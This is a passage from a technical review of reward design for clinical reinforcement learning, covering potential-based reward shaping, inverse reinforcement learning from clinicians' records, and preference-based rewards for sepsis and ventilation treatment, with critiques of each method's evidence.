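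where $H$ is the number of steps per attempt, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $T$ is the total number of steps taken, and $\Delta(s,a)$ is how much worse action $a$ is than the best action in that state. Without the potential, every term has $H^6$. With 18 steps per patient, the limit for each action that the potential helps to rule out is therefore 18 times smaller. The proof requires the potential to be at least as high as the true optimal value everywhere, which an ordinary estimate from confounded records can't promise. It is also a limit on the worst case, so actual learning may speed up by much more or much less.

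In simulations, a program had to cross small grids in which wind could blow it into lava. The program could not sense the wind, but some of the agents that produced the data could. A daring agent of this kind crossed near the lava only when the air was still, so the dangerous route looked safe in the data. The table gives the percentage of states in which the finished program chose the best action.

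| Method | No lava | Lava, easy | Lava, hard | Lava maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Causal ceiling as potential | 76 | 70 | 81 | 90 |
| Highest ordinary estimate as potential | 73 | 52 | 59 | 33 |
| Average ordinary estimate as potential | 74 | 50 | 49 | 24 |
| BCQ, learning from the data alone | 79 | 50 | 67 | 50 |

The row without shaping is not a fair comparison, because that algorithm assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and the grids had penalties. Compared with the ordinary estimates, which are a more informative baseline, the ceiling made little difference where the wind hardly mattered but did much better near lava. BCQ, the method by Fujimoto and colleagues that keeps to recorded actions, also did worse than the ceiling near lava because it learned from the same misleading data.

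### From grids to robots

Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, extended the method to robots with continuous movements. In such tasks, any exact movement has a probability of zero and a program can't check every possible next state, so they trained neural networks to approximate the formula. They replaced the maximum over actions with an average over recorded actions, and the best possible next state with the best one nearby. The result may no longer be a true ceiling, but a potential doesn't have to be one to leave the best policy unchanged.

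They tested it on 18 versions of six simulated robot tasks, each version missing one or more sensor readings that the robots in the data had used. For a hopping robot without its thigh angle, shaping raised the best return from 1,450 to 2,762, though results varied widely between runs. Across all versions, the median was 9% above the unshaped program, while potentials from an ordinary offline method lowered it by 15%. Shaping didn't help when the hopping robot lost its torso angle and all its joint angles.

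A program with a memory of earlier readings averaged 93% above the unshaped program, compared with 29% for the causal potential, but its median was 11% below because it did far better on some tasks and failed on others. In sepsis, such a memory can sometimes reconstruct a missing measurement from the patient's history, but it can't recover a bedside impression that left no trace in the records.

Neither team tested its method on patient data, and several problems would come up if someone did:

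- **The ceiling becomes almost flat with many doses.** If doctors have used all 25 doses in some state, the rarest went to at most 4% of the patients. Assuming that the other 96% would all have survived on it puts the ceiling at 96% or higher. Most states would then have nearly the same potential, and shaping would give almost no guidance.
- **Unrecorded doses can make the ceiling too low.** The formula gives an unrecorded dose the highest possible value, but the algorithm skips it. If a second hospital in the invented example always gave the low dose, its records would put the ceiling at 50%. The method uses the lowest ceiling, so it would take 50% even though the true value is 75%.
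- **The reward limit needs adjusting.** If survival is worth 1 at the end and $b$ is 1 at every step, the ceiling for an 18-step stay can climb to nearly 18. A designer would have to set $b$ to 0 for every step before the last.

The biggest obstacle is that a sepsis program would have to learn its Q-values, as well as its potential, from the confounded records. In both studies, the program used the old data only to build the potential and then learned by trying actions itself. In the invented example, the low dose would lead by 3 points with or without shaping. A causal potential can help a program that then learns in a sound simulator or a trial, but it does not remove confounding from the records.

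### Written requirements and clinical guidelines

A potential can also come from rules that people have already written down. In Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *HPRS*, the input is a list of requirements in three classes: safety, a single target, and comfort. For a self-driving car, these could be never touching a wall, completing a lap, and steering smoothly. The software scores how well the present state meets each requirement. Safety scores are 0 or 1, and the others can take any value between. With one requirement per class, the potential is

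$$\Phi = S + S \cdot T + S \cdot T \cdot C$$

where $S$, $T$ and $C$ are the safety, target and comfort scores. The multiplication sets the priorities. Suppose a hospital chose adequate oxygen as the safety requirement, coming off vasopressors as the target and a normal fluid balance as comfort. A patient with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.8 has a potential of 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9. If oxygen falls too low, the potential drops to 0 whatever the other scores are, and nobody had to choose weights to achieve this.

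Berducci and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated driving and robot tasks with up to seven requirements each. On the hardest walking task, the program was safe and reached its target in 85% of test runs, compared with 29% for a reward written by experts and 3% for a plain sum of the scores. On a humanoid robot, the experts' reward did better, 99% to 74%. The team also ran the trained driving programs on small real cars.

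The base reward is given only for reaching the target. If the guarantee held exactly, the comfort rules could affect how fast the program learns, or which of several equally good policies it learns, but they could not make a comfortable policy better than an uncomfortable one. But a walking robot kept its body at a comfortable angle 80% of the time with the comfort rules and 33% without them.

Part of the explanation may be that the method does not quite have the safe form. The proof assumes no discounting and the formula leaves out $\gamma$, but the training settings for four of the tasks list a discount factor of 0.99. The formula also treats the last step like any other, so a car that finishes its lap comfortably keeps a final potential of 3, one that finishes uncomfortably keeps about 2, and one that crashes keeps 0. Comfort at the finish is then worth as much as the whole base reward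 for the lap. For a car, the designer may have wanted this, but stating it in the base reward would make its weight clear.

Clinical guidelines are an obvious source of such requirements. *Guideline-informed reinforcement learning for mechanical ventilation in critical care* (Den Hengst et al., 2024) added ventilation guidelines to an existing program that chooses ventilator settings, using them both to restrict its actions and to change its reward. Estimates from old records suggested that the modified program could lower 90-day mortality, but such estimates have the weaknesses described earlier.

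Whether a guideline reward is safe depends on how the designer writes it. Giving a point for every step with oxygen saturation in the recommended range has the same flaw as the earlier bonus for stable patients. The rule becomes safe if the designer turns it into a potential of 1 for states in the range and 0 for all others, including the end of treatment. Many ventilation guidelines concern ventilator settings, such as the volume of each breath, and would need a potential that depends on the action. If doctors should never exceed a limit, a ban is simpler than any reward, because with shaping the optimal policy would still use a forbidden setting wherever the base reward favours it.

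### Potentials from vision and language models

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) builds the potential from only a short description of the goal, such as opening a drawer, and pictures of a simulated robot arm at work. A vision-language model, which can process both pictures and text, compared pairs of pictures and chose the one closer to the goal. A smaller network learned to give the preferred pictures higher scores. Müller and Kudenko mapped these scores to between 0 and 0.9 and used them as the potential, which they set to zero at the end of each episode. As the arm reached new positions, the program collected more comparisons, updated the potential and recalculated all the stored shaping rewards.

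The models were small enough to run on one graphics card, and they were often wrong. Their accuracy ranged from 48% to 75% depending on the task, while always choosing the first picture would be right 49.5% of the time. In four of the seven tasks, the model chose the second picture in at least 80% of comparisons, regardless of which picture was shown second.

Shaping still sped up learning in every task where the model did better than chance. On three of the five tasks in the main comparison, adding the learned scores directly to the base reward interfered with learning good policies, which shows the benefit of the safe form. The team also replaced the model with a source of labels whose accuracy they could set. Learning was clearly faster at 60% accuracy and above. Even when every label was wrong, the program eventually learned the task, although it started slowly.

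*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses a language model to build the potential. The model reads a description of the current state, breaks the task into subgoals, and rates progress towards the current subgoal from 0 to 1. The potential is this rating times a constant. The paper tests the idea on a problem with three states, where the best policy stayed the same even with potentials up to 20 times as large as the base reward.

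Their only training experiment gives no evidence about shaping, because they had to switch shaping off when rating every step would have taken weeks on their hardware. The program received only the subgoals and succeeded in 9.3% of attempts, compared with 28.1% for a program without a language model. With three short runs each, this difference could be due to chance. The subgoals didn't help, because their wording never matched the phrases the software used to recognise a completed subgoal, so the program stayed on the first one throughout.

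The proof also has a gap. The shaping term, $\gamma\Phi(s',g) - \Phi(s,g)$, uses the same subgoal $g$ in both places. Suppose the program completes a subgoal and the rating reaches 1, then moves on to the next subgoal, where the rating starts at 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a constant of 1, it gains 0.9 for arriving and loses nothing for leaving, so it keeps 0.9 for each completed subgoal. If the language model proposes an unnecessary stop at an intermediate ward, the program can get more reward by making it, as with the ward bonus discussed earlier. Rating the new state against the new subgoal fixes this, because arrival and departure then use the same number. The three-state check could not reveal the problem because it had no changing subgoals.

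### Learned weights and exploration bonuses

*Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (Hu et al., 2020) introduced BiPaRS, which takes a shaping reward already supplied and learns how much weight to give it in each situation. An inner loop trains a policy on the base reward plus the weighted shaping reward. An outer loop then adjusts the weights to improve the policy's return on the base reward alone. If the supplied reward is harmful, the weights can shrink to zero or turn negative.

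BiPaRS doesn't need a potential, but Bahrpeyma gives it only the fourth grade because it checks the shaping against the base reward without a proof that the best policy stays the same. That check is also the hard part of using BiPaRS in medicine. The outer loop can measure the return directly on a simulated robot, but with sepsis records it would have to rely on off-policy evaluation, and could choose weights that happen to suit the few patients who count towards the estimate.

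Exploration bonuses reward a program for reaching unfamiliar situations. They shrink as the situations become familiar, but they can still lead to a worse final policy. Forbes and colleagues (2024) proposed potential-based intrinsic motivation, which gives the bonuses and then subtracts their total on the last step. At $\gamma = 0.9$, bonuses of 2 and 1 on the first two steps of a three-step episode lead to a deduction of 3.58 on the third, after correcting for discounting. The proof that this method preserves the optimal policy requires that the shaping reward at each step not depend on later actions. Generalized Reward Matching, described earlier, lets the designer spread the deduction over several steps.

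Taking back the whole bonus may also remove its benefit. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with very rare rewards, these corrected bonuses did no better than no bonus. ADOPS, a 2025 method by the same group, adjusts a bonus only as much as needed to keep the best actions ahead, judged by the program's own value estimates. It kept the benefit in that game. Its guarantee holds only if the program settles on a stable policy.

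None of this is much use for learning from fixed records, because a novelty bonus would favour the doses that doctors rarely gave, whose Q-values are the least reliable.

### A safe formula with unreliable data

In a hospital, the safe form limits the effect of a bad potential only if the program can finish learning. A robot arm can recover from wrong labels because it keeps trying until it finds the goal. A program that learns from patient records cannot keep trying, and one that learns on patients could harm some of them while a bad potential slows it down. Errors in the potential that remain in the final policy are likely to be largest for patients whose doctors relied most on information missing from the records.

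The theorem provides a practical test. Every potential should lead to the same best policy, so researchers can train the program with the intended potential, with none, and with the intended one reversed. If the recommended doses differ more across these three versions than across random starts, the policy still depends on the potential, and the researchers shouldn't rely on the guarantee. Even if the doses agree, they could be wrong, because all three programs learn from the same records. The test also needs a base reward, which *medR* lacks even though it uses the potential form.

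## Inferring a reward from clinicians' decisions

A potential only supplements a base reward, so someone still has to decide what earns the base reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward that would explain doctors' recorded decisions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for the best policy. Doctors may agree that steady vital signs and a short time on the ventilator both matter without being able to say how many points each is worth, but their past decisions might show it.

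Inferring a reward from decisions requires assumptions about how the two are related. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* lists the usual assumptions in medicine: the decisions follow one coherent reward, they are optimal or close to it, and the records contain enough expert decisions.

### How the inference works

Take a candidate reward $R$. An algorithm solves the decision problem for it and obtains the optimal Q-values, $Q^*(s,a;R)$. Perfect doctors would always choose the action with the highest Q-value. A more forgiving model lets them choose other actions too, but less often the worse those actions are:

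$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a;R)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a';R)}}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how consistently doctors pick the better action. They choose at random when $\alpha = 0$ and almost always pick the better one when $\alpha$ is very high.

Suppose doctors can keep a patient on a ventilator or take the patient off. Reward A gives 1 point more for keeping the patient on, and reward B gives 1 point more for taking the patient off. With $\alpha = 1$, doctors would keep the patient on 73% of the time under A and 27% of the time under B. If they kept 8 of 10 such patients on, their decisions are about 400 times as probable under A as under B.

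The Bayesian version multiplies this probability by how plausible each reward seemed beforehand, $P(R)$. For the recorded decisions $O$,

$$P(R \mid O) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

There are too many possible rewards to check them all, so the algorithm samples them:

1. Start with some set of reward weights.
2. Change the weights slightly to get a neighbouring candidate.
3. Solve the reinforcement learning problem for the candidate and calculate its $P(R \mid O)$.
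4. If the candidate is more probable than the present weights, move to it. If it is only 0.4 times as probable, move to it with a 40% chance.
5. Repeat many times. The weights visited along the way approximate the whole distribution.

The third step has the usual problem with fixed records. Riachi and colleagues point out that false Q-values for rarely recorded actions can distort the inference. If a candidate reward gives an untried dose a false value of 70, doctors appear to have been wrong not to choose it, and the algorithm may reject a correct reward. They suggest instead rejecting a candidate whenever its policy chooses actions that doctors rarely or never take.

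### Seven weights for ventilation and sedation

*Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) applied the Bayesian method to patients on ventilators. It used 707 MIMIC-III admissions in which the patient received the sedative propofol, 566 for training and 141 for testing. Every ten minutes, the program chose whether the patient should be on the ventilator and which of four sedation levels to use, giving eight possible actions. The state had 13 features, including whether the patient was already on the ventilator.

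The team first tried apprenticeship learning, an older method that adjusts the reward until the program's policy produces the same average features as the experts' decisions. It never converged, which they attributed to features such as length of stay and the number of intubations (insertions of a breathing tube), which depend on many things besides the doctor's skill.

Even with the Bayesian method, the researchers wrote the reward's seven terms by hand, guided by clinicians at a Pennsylvania hospital, and used the algorithm only to infer the weights. The weights add up to 1, so equal weights would be about 0.14 each.

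| Term | Inferred weight |
|---|---|
| Heart rate, breathing rate and blood pH in the normal range | 0.26 |
| Penalty for a sharp change in any of these | 0.06 |
| Coming off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| Each further step off the ventilator | 0.12 |
| Penalty for being off it without meeting the oxygen criteria | 0.08 |
| Each further step on the ventilator | 0.28 |
| Penalty for going back on the ventilator | 0.02 |

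For comparison, they trained policies with equal weights and with three random sets of weights, and counted how often each policy agreed with the doctors on the test data.

| Weights | Ventilation | Sedation | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred | 99.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |
| Equal | 99.6% | 53.9% | 53.5% |
| Random, first set | 45.7% | 51.0% | 23.5% |
| Random, second set | 35.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
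| Random, third set | 34.9% | 54.1% | 17.2% |

The inferred weights barely did better than equal weights, which require no inference. The 99.7% agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because doctors rarely change a patient's ventilator status in any given ten minutes. The test data contain about 1,065 steps per admission. If the status changed three times per admission, a rule that always left it alone would also agree with the doctors 99.7% of the time while missing every change. Riachi and colleagues therefore want to know how many of the real changes the policy catches and how many of the changes it recommends are right.

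The policy agreed with only 44.5% of sedation decisions in the records that the team classed as expert, where patients had one intubation and passed their breathing trials. It agreed with 63.4% of those for patients with several intubations. A method for learning experts' priorities should agree more often with the expert records. Yu and colleagues suggest that experts' rewards are harder to infer, but the expert label is doubtful, since illness rather than a poor decision may make a second intubation necessary.

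### Why different weights gave the same policy

The inferred weights range from 0.02 to 0.28, yet they led to nearly the same decisions as equal weights. Riachi and colleagues suggest that this is because the terms overlap. Taking a patient off the ventilator too early upsets the vital signs and also leads to more hours on the ventilator, so several terms penalize the same mistake. If the mistake lowers each of two terms by one point, weights of 0.3 and 0.1 give the same penalty as weights of 0.1 and 0.3.

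The weights also matter only where the terms disagree, because an action that does better on every term is preferred under any positive weights. None of the seven terms includes the sedative, so the weights can affect sedation only through the sedative's effects on vital signs and ventilation. This may be why the third random set of weights did so badly on ventilation but matched the doctors' sedation about as often as the inferred weights did.

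The random sets show that some differences in weights matter. In all three, a further step off the ventilator had a weight of 0.18 to 0.21, and a further step on it had only 0.04 to 0.10. Both terms have a plus sign in the printed formula, so these weights encourage the program to take patients off the ventilator early, which would explain the low agreement. But the article's text describes the term for staying on the ventilator as a cost. If the printed sign is right, the largest inferred weight rewards keeping patients on the ventilator, which is nearly the opposite of Yu and colleagues' reading that doctors care about shortening ventilation.

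The article also concludes that doctors pay more attention to stable vital signs than to oxygen criteria, on the grounds that age, heart rate and breathing rate had the most influence on the policy with inferred weights. But the same three features had the most influence with equal weights, which contain no information about doctors' priorities. The article gives only one final set of weights, although the sampling produces a distribution, and its width would have shown how closely the records determine the weights.

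### A sepsis reward with terms chosen from data

Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, chose some of the reward terms from data as well. They used a component called a mini-tree to search the records of 14,012 sepsis patients for the measurements that mattered most for mortality. It selected the oxygen pressure in the blood and the prothrombin time, which measures how long blood takes to clot. They combined these with measures from sepsis guidelines, applied tanh to the hourly changes, and used Bayesian inference to set the weights.

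| Measures in the reward | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|
| SOFA and its short bedside version | 14.5% |
| Blood pressure and lactate | 17.2% |
| Oxygen pressure and prothrombin time | 14.7% |
| Blood pressure, lactate, oxygen pressure and prothrombin time | 11.3% |
| All six | 12.2% |
| Doctors' own decisions | 14.5% |

The best combination leaves out SOFA, the usual choice in hand-written sepsis rewards. However, the mortality figures are weak evidence because Yu and Huang estimated each policy's return and converted it to mortality using a curve that relates Q-values to deaths among recorded patients. The curve may mostly reflect that very ill patients have low Q-values and often die, which does not show that a policy with a higher return would save them.

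The result also conflicts with the method's assumption that the doctors' decisions were nearly optimal under the inferred reward. If they were, the best policy under that reward should resemble theirs and earn about the same return. Instead, the learned policies generally gave 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than the doctors did, and the best one had an estimated return of 0.23, compared with −0.03 for the doctors. Either the doctors were far from optimal under this reward, or the program's estimates were wrong.

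### Many rewards explain the same decisions

Even unlimited records of excellent doctors would not determine the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that the logarithm of how often doctors choose each action is always one solution. Suppose that in some state they give 70% of patients a high dose, 20% a low dose and 10% nothing. The rewards are then log 0.7 = −0.36, log 0.2 = −1.61 and log 0.1 = −2.30. Under the maximum-entropy model, a close relative of the choice model above, these rewards reproduce the doctors' behaviour exactly, even though they do not measure the patient's health. Their exponentials add up to 1 in every state, so the future value of every state is zero and only the immediate rewards matter.

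All the other solutions differ from this one by a potential-based term. Shaping is safe because adding such a term does not change behaviour, but this also makes inference ambiguous, since behaviour is the same with or without the term.

Researchers have to add an assumption that selects one reward, and a common choice is that giving no treatment has a reward of zero in every state. If only the present decision mattered, the rewards in the example would become 1.95 for the high dose, 0.69 for the low dose and 0 for no treatment. When later decisions matter, the method trains a classifier to predict the doctors' choices, then solves a Bellman equation for the one reward that satisfies the assumption. The assumption is hard to defend for sepsis, though, because it gives the same immediate reward for not treating a nearly recovered patient as for not treating a patient in shock.

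The choice makes no difference when researchers compare policies for the same patients with the same discount factor, because all the solutions give the same differences in value, but it matters when they use the reward elsewhere. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that even a slight change in the discount factor or the transitions can leave an inferred reward with the wrong best policy. Changing the discount factor causes the same kind of error as omitting it from a shaping term. If a reward inferred at $\gamma_1$ contains a hidden potential-based term, using it at $\gamma_2$ leaves an extra reward of $(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\,\Phi(s')$ at every step. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95 and a potential of 500, that is 20 points per step. The doctors' decisions put no limit on $\Phi$, so this extra reward can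 outweigh the rest of the reward.

A change in transitions causes a similar problem. Suppose a dose helps half the patients and harms the other half. A reward of +10 for each patient helped and −10 for each patient harmed averages zero, as does a reward of zero for every patient, so doctors would behave the same under either. At a hospital where the dose helps 80% of patients, the first reward averages 6 and the second still averages 0.

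### Can a reward fitted to current practice improve it?

Inferring a reward from doctors' decisions assumes that those decisions are already nearly optimal, in which case doctors could learn little from a program. Riachi and colleagues therefore object that treating records as demonstrations of optimal behaviour undermines the goal of improving on current practice.

Doctors may share a good aim but pursue it unevenly, so a policy that always chose the best action under their shared reward could do better than they do. Skalse and Abate show that the choice model can recover a reward with the right best policy as long as doctors choose the best action more often than any other in every state. By contrast, a model that assumes doctors always act optimally tolerates no error in that assumption. The method can thus correct occasional mistakes but not common habits. If most doctors give too much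 fluid in some state, the inferred reward will favour too much fluid there. In sepsis, where the right doses are unsettled, common habits are what researchers hope to improve.

It is also hard to tell from records which decisions were mistakes. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which treatment A is best for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B is best for the rest. Doctors always choose correctly, but the records leave out blood pressure. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may then infer that B is better and that doctors are wrong a quarter of the time, since this fits the records as well as the true explanation does.

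Their method first infers an ordinary reward, then looks for the smallest adjustments for each patient that would make the doctors' decisions look optimal. On intensive care records of patients with low blood pressure, the ordinary reward matched 63.2% of decisions and the adjusted rewards matched 89.4%. This improvement alone means little, because the method can adjust 120 numbers for each stay. With time as the only recorded feature, the adjusted rewards still matched 90.2%. The size of the adjustments is more informative, and it fell from 13.7 with time alone to 5.6 with all the recorded measurements. The method assumes that the remaining 5.6 reflects what doctors saw at the bedside, but it could instead reflect mistakes.

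### Learning only from good decisions

One remedy is to learn only from patients who did well, as Yu and colleagues did in their ventilation study by excluding patients who were not successfully discharged. Riachi and colleagues warn that this favours mild cases. If 90 of 100 mildly ill patients survive and 40 of 100 severely ill ones do, mild cases make up half of all the records but 69% of the survivors' records.

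Fitting the reward only to patients who survived also does little to correct clinicians' habits. Suppose that 90 of 100 similar patients receive treatment A and 45 of them survive, while 10 receive treatment B and 8 survive. B has the better survival rate, but 45 of the 53 survivors received A, so the fitted reward still favours A.

A patient's outcome may also not reflect the quality of every treatment decision, so Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Imitator*, sort decisions individually. In their main sepsis version, they count how many of three measures (SOFA, lactate and blood pressure) get worse after each treatment step, and label the step poor if the count is above the average for similar patients. They then build a good policy, a poor policy and an even mixture of the two, and fit a reward that ranks the good policy first, the mixture second and the poor policy last. A program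 trained on this reward had an estimated mortality of 11.87%, compared with 21.36% for the doctors. The effective sample size was only 860 of 37,915 treatment steps, and the mortality estimate again depends on a relationship between returns and deaths in the records. The labelling rule is also written by hand, so the ad hoc design has moved from the reward to the labels.

*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) also weights individual decisions, based on patients' outcomes and how much expert and non-expert clinicians' choices differ at each point. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) notes that comparing courses of treatment is another way to relax the assumption that clinicians' decisions are optimal.

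In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) rely on agreement among doctors instead of outcomes. They infer a reward from all the records, drop the half of the courses of treatment that depart furthest from it, and infer the reward again. They found no link between the dropped courses and death in hospital for low blood pressure (p = 0.29) or sepsis (p = 0.51). This result gives little reason to treat departures from the consensus as mistakes, though they point out that death is a crude measure of the quality of care.

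### A starting point or a description

Riachi and colleagues also defend a more modest use of inferred rewards, as a useful starting point for a designer. A new policy should stay close to what doctors do, so they expect its reward to be close to the doctors' reward. The ventilation study is evidence against this, because two very different sets of reward weights led to almost the same policy. If similar policies can have such different rewards, a designer has little reason to expect a good reward near the inferred one.

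Shaping is a safer way to use the inferred reward. A researcher could keep survival as the base reward and use each state's value under the inferred reward as the potential, set to zero at the end of the episode, so that mistaken priorities would not change the best policy. The best policy could change if a designer instead added to the survival reward the logarithm of the probability that doctors choose each dose. This would subtract 4.6 points for a dose they choose 1% of the time and only 0.7 for one they choose half the time. The penalty would act much like the rules that keep offline policies close to the records, and may be worth using for that purpose.

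Inferred rewards could also describe how doctors differ, without assuming that any of them is right. Riachi and colleagues suggest that a doctor who treats early may prefer prevention, and that one who orders many tests may be more averse to risk. Bovenzi and colleagues similarly compare groups of patients. In their results for low blood pressure, the treatment of Black patients departed further from the consensus reward than the treatment of White patients did, although they attribute this difference to sepsis in the paper's introduction.

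Describing doctors' aims is the use that depends most on finding the right reward. Skalse and Abate note that a wrong reward can be good enough for a program that only imitates someone, but not for a study of that person's motives. Two doctors with the same aims may seem to have different rewards because one treats sicker patients or notices things that the records leave out. A fair comparison would need similar patients, the same discount factor and the same rule for selecting a reward, and it should report the whole range of rewards that fit each doctor's decisions.

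## Learning a reward from comparisons between patient courses

A doctor who can't name the best dose at each step may still be able to tell which of two patients had the better course. *Preference-based reward learning* fits a reward function to such judgements, so it does not have to assume that the recorded treatment was close to optimal. The method grew out of human feedback on the behaviour of programs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and video games.

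### From one judgement to a reward for each step

The usual model, called the Bradley-Terry model, adds up the step rewards of each course and turns the two totals into a probability that a judge prefers course A to course B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}, \qquad R(A) = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t)$$

The predicted probability that one patient course is judged better than another depends only on the difference between their total rewards. It is 50% when the totals are equal, 73% for a course that leads by 1 point and 95% for one that leads by 3 points. Fitting means adjusting the step rewards to make the judgements people made as probable as possible.

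Take two invented patients with four steps each. Patient A spends one step on vasopressors and three off them, patient B spends three on and one off, and a doctor prefers A's course. Suppose the reward consists of just two numbers, one for a step on vasopressors and one for a step off them, and both start at 0. The model then gives A a 50% chance of being preferred. The algorithm changes each number by

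$$\text{step size} \times (1 - P) \times (\text{count in A} - \text{count in B})$$

With a step size of 0.5, the reward for a step off vasopressors rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, and the reward for a step on them falls by 0.5. A's total is now 1 and B's is −1, so the predicted probability rises to 88%.

The doctor never mentioned vasopressors, and may have preferred A because the patient in B went home on dialysis. The algorithm gives credit to whatever differs between the two courses, so it needs many varied pairs to separate the real reasons from the accidental ones. Christiano and colleagues used short clips, which limits the number of possible reasons, but a hospital stay has far more.

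### Scores from discharge summaries

Asking doctors to compare thousands of pairs would be expensive. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues use discharge summaries instead, in a method they call CN-PR (Clinical Narrative-informed Preference Rewards). A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, reads each summary and scores the patient's course:

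| Score | Course |
|---|---|
| 1 | Death after a rapid collapse that treatment might have changed |
| 2 | Death after a long or largely irreversible decline |
| 3 | Survival with severe lasting harm, or close to the end of life |
| 4 | Survival with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survival with good recovery |

The model also rates, from 0 to 1, how much the summary reveals about sepsis treatment. The summary of a stay that was mostly about heart surgery gets a low relevance rating, even if the patient's outcome is clear.

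The team then forms pairs in which the course with the higher score counts as preferred. A neural network receives the patient's 48 measurements and the two drug doses at each four-hour step and produces a reward. For a preferred course $i$ and a worse course $j$, training minimises

$$w_{ij}\,\log\!\big(1 + e^{\,m_{ij} - (R_i - R_j)}\big), \qquad w_{ij} = \Delta_{ij}\,\eta_i\,\eta_j, \qquad m_{ij} = m_0 + \alpha\,\Delta_{ij}$$

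plus a penalty on large rewards. Here $\Delta_{ij}$ is the gap between the scores and the $\eta$s are the relevance ratings. Without the weight $w$ and the margin $m$, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. The margin demands a bigger lead where the scores are further apart, and the weight makes such pairs count for more.

Suppose $m_0$ and $\alpha$ are both 0.5 and the preferred course leads by 1 point. If a pair has scores of 5 and 1 and both relevance ratings are 0.9, the required lead is 2.5 and the pair contributes 3.24 × 1.70 = 5.5 to the loss. If the scores are 5 and 4 and the ratings are 0.9 and 0.5, the required lead is only 1 and the pair contributes 0.45 × 0.69 = 0.3. The network therefore learns mostly from pairs of well-documented sepsis cases with very different scores.

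Tan and colleagues used 25,370 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database used in the early sepsis studies. Each record covers at most 72 hours around the diagnosis. For external validation, they trained a second reward network on the measurements that both databases share and applied it unchanged to 4,404 patients from Amsterdam. This tests the network but not the language model's reading of notes.

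Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries. The weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large disagreements most, was 0.910 between the model and a clinician and 0.917 between two clinicians. The model seems to score these summaries about as well as a clinician. Some of this agreement is easy to reach, though, because each summary records whether the patient died, which is enough to separate scores of 1 and 2 from the rest. Agreement on relevance was lower, at 0.661 between the model and a clinician and 0.684 between two clinicians.

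### Correlations with outcomes

Tan and colleagues compared CN-PR with a reward for survival alone, the SOFA-lactate reward, and a reward based on NEWS2, a score that adds up points for abnormal vital signs. They summed each reward over each patient's course and correlated the totals with outcomes. As a control, they retrained the network on scores shuffled among patients.

| Reward | Death | Days without organ support | Time to end of shock | Vasopressor dose | Discharge destination |
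|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN-PR | −0.57 | 0.48 | −0.22 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Survival only | −0.64 | 0.38 | −0.08 | −0.15 | 0.41 |
| SOFA-lactate | −0.63 | 0.30 | −0.03 | −0.08 | 0.40 |
| NEWS2 | −0.48 | 0.22 | −0.12 | −0.17 | 0.41 |
| Shuffled scores | 0.03 | −0.06 | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.02 |

CN-PR has the strongest correlation with everything except death. The survival reward correlates more strongly with death because it is calculated from survival. (Its correlation falls short of −1 because death has only two values and the totals have many. With 15% deaths and a different total for every patient, even a perfect separation of survivors from the dead would give only about −0.62.) The pattern was the same in Amsterdam, with −0.69 for CN-PR and −0.76 for the survival reward.

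The shuffled control shows that the correlations come from the scores rather than the fitting procedure, but not that the scores contain anything beyond the outcomes in the table. The summaries include the discharge destination, and the prompt explains that going home generally means a good recovery and that hospice care strongly favours a 3. The correlation of 0.59 with discharge destination therefore results partly from the summaries and the prompt.

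The correlation with vasopressor dose has a similar weakness. The network takes the doses as input, and sicker patients get more drugs and lower scores, so it can learn to treat a high dose as a bad sign in itself. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) shows the general problem in a causal diagram that includes nuisance variables, which don't affect the true reward, and features that do affect it but that the learner can't observe. In sepsis, the dose can stand in for the unrecorded bedside impression discussed earlier. CN-PR penalised higher doses of both drugs in patients with SOFA scores below 5, which may be medically sound but is also what a confounded reward would do.

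### Agreement with the learned policies

The team trained one policy on each reward with the same offline algorithm. They then measured how far each patient's real doses were from each policy's recommendations and used regression to relate this distance to outcomes, adjusting for age, other illnesses and condition at the start. They used this method instead of off-policy evaluation because the policies had different goals. The table shows the differences in outcomes associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in distance.

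| Policy | Odds of death | Days without organ support (of 7) | Hours to end of shock | Fluid per step (mL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN-PR | × 1.62 | −0.84 | +7.8 | +61 |
| Survival only | × 1.65 | −0.62 | +5.1 | +18 |
| SOFA-lactate | × 1.65 | −0.64 | +5.4 | +17 |
| NEWS2 | × 1.36 | −0.49 | +6.5 | +32 |
| Random doses | × 0.99 | +0.21 | −4.2 | +15 |

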